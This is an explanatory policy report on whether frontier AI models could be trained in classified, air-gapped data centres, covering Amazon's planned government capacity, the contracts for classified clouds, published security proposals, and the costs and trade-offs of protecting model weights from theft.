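Training new models in a secure facility would require a very large one. In November 2025, Amazon announced a plan on roughly that scale. It would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government capacity, with construction to begin in 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 0.8 gigawatts on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research group Epoch AI. At a single site, Amazon's planned capacity would rival the largest AI data centre in the world, but the company plans to divide it among regions that hold different kinds of government data.

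### What has Amazon promised, and what has it built?

The $50 billion is about 83 times the $600 million ceiling on C2S, but the comparison is loose because the ceiling limited agencies' orders and Amazon's figure is the most it says it will invest. Amazon's maximum investment works out to about $38 billion per gigawatt. The company has not published how it will divide the money between chips, which are out of date within a few years, and buildings and power equipment, which last far longer.

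Amazon will divide the 1.3 gigawatts between its classified regions and GovCloud, which is unclassified. It has not published the split, so the classified share could be most of the capacity or a small part of it. MeriTalk noted that Amazon also gave no locations or detailed construction schedule. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) reports that the project will "ultimately" add 1.3 gigawatts, which suggests that the capacity will arrive in stages.

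A year later there is little public sign of progress. Amazon mentioned the plan again in June 2026 but did not report finishing any part of it. NNSA launched its cloud for nuclear secrets the same month but did not give its capacity. Epoch AI names no government agency among the users of the data centres it lists. However, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the list covered only 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, so a government site could easily be missing from it.

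Amazon and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced the most specific plan for classified AI in August 2026. They said they would install 100,000 Nvidia chips for government work at Impact Level 6 and above, which excludes GovCloud. They gave no completion date and did not say whether these chips were part of the $50 billion plan. AWS expects to add 2 million Nvidia chips, 20 times as many, across its worldwide infrastructure in 2027 and 2028. The "AI Zone" that Amazon is building in Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN, a local AI company, could have up to 150,000 chips, which is also more than the classified project.

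### How many chips could 1.3 gigawatts run?

A data centre has to power its AI chips and also the servers, network equipment and cooling that support them. Dividing a whole site's power by its computing capacity accounts for all of this.

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". One unit is the peak performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment. By Epoch AI's projection, it has had about 820,000 H100-equivalents since June 2026, which works out to 1.26 kilowatts each. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has newer or more efficient equipment, at about 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

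These figures leave out cooling. Epoch AI adds about 20% to account for it at Amazon's sites. Amazon has not said whether its 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling. If it does, about 1.08 gigawatts would be left for the computers.

| Efficiency of the equipment | H100-equivalents if 1.3 GW includes cooling | H100-equivalents if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Like New Carlisle | 860,000 | 1.0 million |
| Like Colossus 2 | 1.3 million | 1.5 million |
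| Like Meta's Hyperion site, as projected for 2028 | 2.5 million | 2.9 million |

New Carlisle is probably the best guide to what Amazon could have installed in 2026, because Amazon built it. The last row may be closer to what the government sites would contain if Amazon fills them in 2028. All the figures are rough, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

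### How does the plan compare with the largest AI sites?

| Site | Power for computers, November 2026 | Planned power for computers |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | Below 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Below 824 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
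| Amazon's government plan, all regions together | None announced | About 1,080–1,300 MW, no date |

Amazon's plan therefore adds up to about one New Carlisle. Amazon has already built a site of that size for a commercial customer, so getting enough chips and electricity is feasible. But since mid-2024 the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that if training runs kept growing at the same rate, the largest one in two years could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's government regions might reach that total with 2028 equipment, but only if all of them worked on the same model.

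AWS's six government regions, two at each security level, almost certainly could not work together on one training run. During training, each chip processes a small part of the data, and the chips then combine their results to adjust the weights before starting the next part. They repeat this many thousands of times, so they need extremely fast connections. A Top Secret region and a GovCloud region cannot have such a connection, because the air gap exists to prevent it. If AWS divided the 1.3 gigawatts equally, each region would get about 217 megawatts, roughly a fifth of what New Carlisle has now.

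Two regions at the same classification level could be linked more easily. AWS vice president Dave Levy said in a December 2025 talk that AWS keeps classified work synchronised between its Secret regions across the continent, according to an automatic transcript posted by Kazuya (*AWS re:Invent 2025*). But synchronising files and programs between two regions usually takes much less traffic than training one model across them.

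The 100,000 Nvidia chips would also provide much less compute than the largest sites have. Even if each chip did the work of five H100s, the total would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 has.

A government may not need to match the record. Large sites often run many jobs at once, so a developer can train a strong model on part of one. In mid-2024 the leading data centres had only about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The planned classified capacity would probably exceed that, and better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. A government could plausibly train a very capable model in a classified region, but competing companies would have several times as much equipment.

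### What gets harder as a classified site grows?

No public source describes a gigawatt data centre built under the rules for SCIFs. The rules are public, as are the size and speed of commercial construction, but the effects of applying the rules to construction at that scale and speed mostly have to be inferred. The closest source is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including executives of companies that design and build data centres, and concludes that securing a national AI project "wouldn't be easy".

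**Construction.** The largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. The SCIF rules would probably slow this down, although a large company with an experienced government partner should need less time than the three years or more that AWS estimates for a contractor's SCIF. If the rules added even one year, the record for power at a single site would grow to 2.3 times its current level in that year at the recent rate. Builders would also have to control who enters a site with a huge workforce and many suppliers. The shortage of accredited space that The Next Web describes would probably be worse for whole campuses than for a few racks.

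**Inspection.** Suppose a site has a million chips, eight to a server, and a technician spends an hour checking each server. That would take 125,000 hours, or about 63 people working for a year, which is cheap in a $50 billion project. An hour's inspection would find a foreign device attached to a circuit board, but it would be very unlikely to find a malicious change inside a chip. A more thorough examination might destroy the chip, so inspectors could do it only on a sample. The government would still have to trust the factories, as it probably does for today's classified regions.

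If the same site replaced its million chips every four years, staff would have to remove and install nearly 700 a day. A classified operator may have to destroy old or faulty parts that could still hold secrets, whereas a commercial operator can sell the old ones and return the faulty ones to their maker. The classified operator also has to check every new delivery. The site would therefore need a permanent cleared workforce as well as cleared builders.

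Levy compared the 1.3 gigawatts with the Hoover Dam, which he said produces about 2 gigawatts. Few places can supply that much electricity, and a classified site also needs defensible land and enough nearby workers with security clearances. The site would also be impossible to hide. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres partly by examining their cooling equipment in satellite photographs, and a foreign intelligence service can do the same. The location and approximate size would be known, so secrecy measures would have to protect what happens inside.

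A cloud company cannot rent idle chips in a classified region to the public, as it can in an ordinary region. As an illustration, suppose half of the $50 billion goes on chips that last five years. They would cost $5 billion a year, so leaving them idle 40% of the time would waste $2 billion a year. AWS has widened the market somewhat by opening its Secret infrastructure to defence contractors, who can use it to train models on sensitive operational data. But Amazon has offered the new capacity only to current and future government customers, so a frontier developer would need a new arrangement to train a commercial model there.

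A cloud company with expensive machines and irregular government demand could find such an arrangement attractive, because a long training run would use the idle time. But the agencies might need those machines during a crisis, while the developer was halfway through a run. The NSA worried about priority even when its only competitors for capacity were other intelligence agencies. The developer's researchers would also need clearances to enter, and many could not get them.

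### Has anyone trained a frontier model in a classified region?

No public evidence shows that a frontier model has been trained from scratch in a classified cloud. The known cases involve models that companies had already trained elsewhere. When Microsoft put a GPT-4-based model into its air-gapped cloud in 2024, Sheetal Patel of the CIA described "a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data", according to Fortune (2024). Officials could use existing models on secret files without building their own.

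In March 2026, even further training of existing models on classified data was still only a proposal. *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on such data. It called this "a new development", according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Models were already answering questions in classified settings, including to help analyse targets in Iran. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, admit company staff only if they had clearances, and test the idea on unclassified data first.

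AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, describes how such training could work. The model first learns to write briefings and answer requests for information. It then trains on a library of classified data inside an air-gapped system, and cleared analysts correct and rank its answers. Adapting an existing model this way normally takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to create a frontier model, so the 100,000 planned chips would be ample.

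The Pentagon was still relying on commercial models in September 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, said the department wanted several suppliers because the leading model can change every month. The department did not have to train a replacement itself because it switched to models that other companies had already trained.

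A secret training run remains possible, but a larger one would be harder to hide. A run that filled a site like New Carlisle would need a campus visible from space, enormous deliveries of chips and a large team of scarce researchers. Outsiders would probably notice the site, though they might not learn its purpose. A smaller run, on a few thousand chips in an existing classified data centre, could easily have escaped public attention.

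## Which parts of the arrangement could protect frontier developers?

To help a company train a frontier model behind an air gap, a government would need a contract that specifies who pays, who runs the machines and who controls access to the facility. Three arrangements handle these questions differently. C2S gave the intelligence agencies their own copy of Amazon's cloud. AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, launched on 30 June 2026, lets defence contractors run their own classified work in AWS's Secret region. CoreWeave and Leidos plan to put a commercial AI cloud inside SCIFs.

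### The three contracts compared

| | C2S | Secret Cloud for Industry | CoreWeave and Leidos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose work it holds | The intelligence agencies' | Defence contractors' classified work | Intelligence and defence agencies' |
| Who pays | The agencies, by use, after Amazon built it | The contractor, by use, with some AWS credits | Federal agencies, if their budgets allow |
| Who operates it | AWS | AWS | CoreWeave runs the platform and Leidos handles cyber operations |
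| Who accredits it | The intelligence agencies | DISA approves the cloud and DCSA the contractor's use of it | Government officials, with help from Leidos |
| Who may use it | Agency staff with permission | Cleared companies and research institutions | Not announced, but presumably cleared staff |
| Status | C2E has replaced it | In use | A plan with no named site |

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees companies that hold classified information. Before the new service, these companies generally had to buy and maintain their own computers for classified work. Now a contractor can connect to AWS's Secret region over a private line from its existing secure facility. Amazon says a new classified environment takes days to set up instead of months, and that Northrop Grumman's first project would otherwise have needed months of hardware purchases.

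Those days start only after the contractor has its clearance and secure rooms, which take longer to get. AWS also needed several years of work with DISA and DCSA before it could offer the service, according to MeriTalk. A developer that wanted similar terms for an AI model might face another long negotiation, even if the machines were ready.

The plan that CoreWeave (2026) announced with Leidos is the only one of the three designed for AI from the start. It would offer secure environments for training as well as running models, on the same technology that CoreWeave's commercial customers use. Leidos would fit the system to the agencies' work and support its accreditation, but the government would decide whether to accredit it. This division of labour could suit a frontier developer, which knows how to train models but has little experience of running a SCIF. So far the companies have announced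 only intentions, and how much computing power there is depends on what agencies can afford.

### Why a defence contractor is the closest match

C2S protected the secrets of its customer, the government. Under Secret Cloud for Industry, the customer is a private company, which runs its own workloads and pays for the computing it uses, while AWS operates the machines in a government-approved region. A frontier developer protecting its weights would want much the same terms.

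However, a contractor such as Northrop Grumman has secrets because it does classified work under a government contract, even if it owns the programs and systems. A developer's weights are a commercial secret, which officials may have no power to classify. Northrop Grumman can also earn money from its work without putting it on the internet, whereas most AI developers have to serve their models to the public.

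The rules on citizenship and clearances still apply. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance doesn't give its foreign researchers access or turn a commercial training run into a classified project.

Competing developers would also need to trust the cloud provider to keep their secrets separate. AWS gives each contractor its own "tenancy", or separate area, within a region that the Defense Department also uses. Defense Hub's *AWS Built a Classified Cloud for Select Contractors*, a newsletter article, notes that the public accounts do not explain how AWS keeps one contractor's secrets separate from a competitor's. An AI developer may also be competing with the cloud provider itself, because Google and Microsoft both sell classified clouds and develop their own models. A developer might therefore insist on a site to itself. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards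 for AI* uses that arrangement, with one owner and one user, as its model of a frontier training site.

### What have people proposed?

Several writers want the government to help secure frontier AI, but the best-known proposals are not modelled on the CIA's cloud. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most ambitious in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He calls for air-gapped data centres for both training and inference, with security like that of the most secure military bases, and wants all research staff to work in SCIFs.

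Aschenbrenner argues that only a government has the authority and expertise to protect model weights from foreign spies. A company can't threaten employees with prison for leaking secrets as the state can, and it knows less about how foreign spies work. He cites a security expert who thought that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%. This is one unnamed person's estimate, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

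His chapter on security compares AI with the atomic bomb and never mentions C2S or its successors. But in a June 2024 podcast, which the newsletter Control Plane quotes, he predicted "a joint venture between cloud providers, labs, and the government". That sounds much like the CIA's cloud arrangement plus an AI developer, though he did not make the comparison in that passage.

IFP's *Special Compute Zones*, written in early 2025, proposes that the government speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI sites of at least 5 gigawatts each, almost four times the capacity of Amazon's whole government plan. In return, the companies would have to protect their models from foreign states. IFP recommends existing standards that mostly cover sensitive but unclassified information, and acknowledges that they are not enough. It therefore wants intelligence agencies to advise on the design,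 try to break in, and help screen staff. It cites grants for chip factories and electricity grids as precedents for attaching security conditions to federal money.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared data centre construction a national security imperative and directed federal agencies to use AI in their daily work, according to American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026). Building more data centres does not in itself secure any of them against a foreign state. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry at the national laboratories. Some of those laboratories already guard nuclear secrets, which makes them plausible hosts for a sealed site, but $150 million is only 0.3% of what Amazon says it may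 spend on its government regions.

In 2024 RAND thought level 5 security was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes level 5 sites for running finished models. RAND says companies could build these sites with proven technology. The sites would rely on strict internal divisions, one-way links and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. But their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for most customers, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

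The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has the clearest link to the classified clouds because it builds on the requirements for Secret clouds and SCIFs, though not on the contracts for those clouds. It replaces classified information with "SL5-protected information", which covers the models and secrets that a developer chooses to protect.

NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July, starts from high-performance computing rather than intelligence community cloud contracts. High-performance computing is the field of scientific supercomputers, whose designs shaped today's AI data centres. The comparison is sensible for technical advice, since supercomputers and AI sites both link thousands of processors to work on one job. It is less helpful for deciding who should own, fund and inspect a secure site.

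### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer trains a model for four months in a sealed site, tests it for two, and then sells it for a year, until better models replace it. These durations are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

1. **Preparation.** Researchers write the training program in their ordinary offices and send it into the site through a checked transfer. The air gap does not protect their know-how at this stage, because the program is still on office computers. Aschenbrenner quotes an indictment of a Google engineer who allegedly took the company's files by pasting them into a notes app, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them.
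2. **Training.** The site creates the weights and holds the only copy. Hackers on the internet can't reach it, but someone may have tampered with the equipment before it arrived. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a national project built from today's parts could have Chinese back doors deep inside its data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years.
3. **Testing.** A small team questions the model and measures its behaviour through software that never hands over the weights. The weights remain well protected.
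4. **Use inside the company.** Other researchers want to use the model before its release. If they work at terminals inside the site, the gap stays intact. If the site sends answers to their offices, it needs an outward link, and the developer has to rely on limits on outgoing data.
5. **Release.** The developer copies the weights to commercial data centres so that customers can use them. **The site stops protecting the model here.**
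6. **Sale.** The original is as safe as it ever was, but a thief can steal one of the other copies instead.

In this example, the site protects the weights for six of the 18 months. That may still be very valuable, because a rival that would have stolen the finished model at the end of training has to wait at least two more months, while the developer learns what the model can do and prepares defences against its misuse. If the model is good at finding software flaws, two months could be enough to fix many of them.

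The developer could delay the fifth step by serving customers from inside the site, but this would restore the connection that the air gap was meant to remove. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there is no reliable way to put an AI system online and be sure nobody can extract its weights. He contrasts this with cryptography, where decades of experience show that a system can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it.

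A better option might be to keep the strongest model inside the secured facility and sell a smaller one trained on its answers. A thief who broke into a commercial data centre would then get only the smaller model. This works well if the developer gets enough value from using the strongest model for its own research. But if customers will pay only for the best model, the developer will lose them to a competitor that releases its own best model.

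The release step also makes an ordinary classified region a poor place to train a commercial model. The developer would have to move perhaps 2 terabytes of model weights from the high side to the low side, the direction classified networks are built to restrict. No inspector could find secrets in the weights by reading them.

A developer would do better with a separate site built to similar rules but holding no government secrets. The site could borrow its ownership and payment terms from Secret Cloud for Industry and add the guaranteed minimum payment from C2S. It could also pair an AI cloud company with an experienced security contractor, as CoreWeave and Leidos do. However, no government official would have a clear duty to accredit it. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a company's own certification would give real assurance by comparison.

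### Could the government require it?

Officials may have no power to classify a developer's weights. If so, they could not order the company to treat the weights as Top Secret. They would need a new law, a contract, or a benefit valuable enough that developers would accept its conditions.

IFP favours the last of these and would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government lend money to industries that matter for national defence. It argues that the act might also let officials speed up or waive environmental reviews, because the act allows such lending "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP admits that waiving the reviews would break with current practice. The argument for attaching security conditions to a loan is much stronger, since federal grants already carry such conditions.

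Developers also have reason to worry about letting the government control access to the sites that hold their models. The Defense Department banned Anthropic from its work after a dispute over two contract terms. If the only copy of Anthropic's next model had been in a site that needed the department's approval, the department could have threatened to close the site or keep the weights inside. A developer could reduce this risk by writing a right to remove the weights into the contract and having a different agency inspect the site. Neither measure would fully protect it from a government willing to use emergency powers.

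### Who would pay?

The agencies paid for C2S because they needed a cloud, and defence contractors pay for Secret Cloud for Industry because it replaces computers they would otherwise have to buy. A frontier developer already has somewhere to train its models, so a sealed site would add to its costs and mostly benefit other people.

AWS is offering contractors up to $20 million in credits over three years to help them move. IFP puts the capital cost of a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips at about $45,000 per chip, so $20 million would build one with about 440 chips. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips, and frontier training runs have become much larger since. Credits on that scale can help Northrop Grumman move a project, but they would be a tiny share of a frontier developer's budget.

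IFP proposes to reward developers by saving them time. Spread over four years, an H100 and its share of the data centre cost about $11,250 a year, while its electricity costs about $550. Halving the price of electricity would save about $275 per chip each year, but leaving a chip idle for one month wastes about $940. If the government could get a site connected to power several months sooner, a developer might accept considerable extra security in return.

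The government may not be able to deliver that much speed. Bazilian and Owens (2026) point out in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* that federal land removes one obstacle, but developers still need a lease, an environmental review, a power supply and finance. If the security rules added a year to construction, they could cancel out the time saved on permitting.

### Would it favour a few suppliers?

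The CIA's experience with AWS suggests that a government requirement for sealed training would, at least at first, favor the cloud company approved before its rivals, because its customers would find it hard to leave. Secret Cloud for Industry is available only from AWS and, so far, only in its Secret-East region. The requirement could leave smaller developers dependent on two or three cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

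CoreWeave lacks AWS's long record with classified work, so it has partnered with Leidos, a contractor that has one. If other companies can also hire this expertise, fewer of them will need a decade of their own experience to enter the market. CoreWeave has a commercial reason to enter too, since The Next Web notes that it depends heavily on a handful of very large customers.

An open standard would help too, because any company that met it could compete. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people, some of them from AI companies, have worked with the task force behind the draft for level 5. Their involvement makes the rules more practical, but it also lets today's large companies help write the requirements that newcomers will have to meet.

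### Would it slow research too much?

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads that task force, made several of the strongest objections herself in the 2025 talk *Security*. She said that government clearances take too long for the AI industry, that its many foreign staff would be impossible to replace, and that dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much. Leading engineers also do not want to move to a data centre in the desert. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a startup.

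Nevo told AI Frontiers that level 5 does not require a whole company to work in a SCIF, because most research does not need direct access to the full weights of the best model. His approach is more practical than Aschenbrenner's plan to put every researcher in a SCIF, but it leaves more of the company's know-how in ordinary offices.

Aschenbrenner argues that the country should accept slower research in exchange for better security. A 10% slowdown could hurt a company that slowed down alone, but if every American developer did the same, none would fall behind the others. The country would keep most of its lead over China instead of losing it to theft. He also thinks that adding security gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown later.

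His argument depends on how long the lead is. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and lose 10% of a year's progress, or 1.2 months, to security. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such a theft that year by more than 10 percentage points. With a lead of only three months, it would have to cut the chance by more than 40 points. A shorter lead therefore favors sealing off a few finished models over moving all research behind the air gap.
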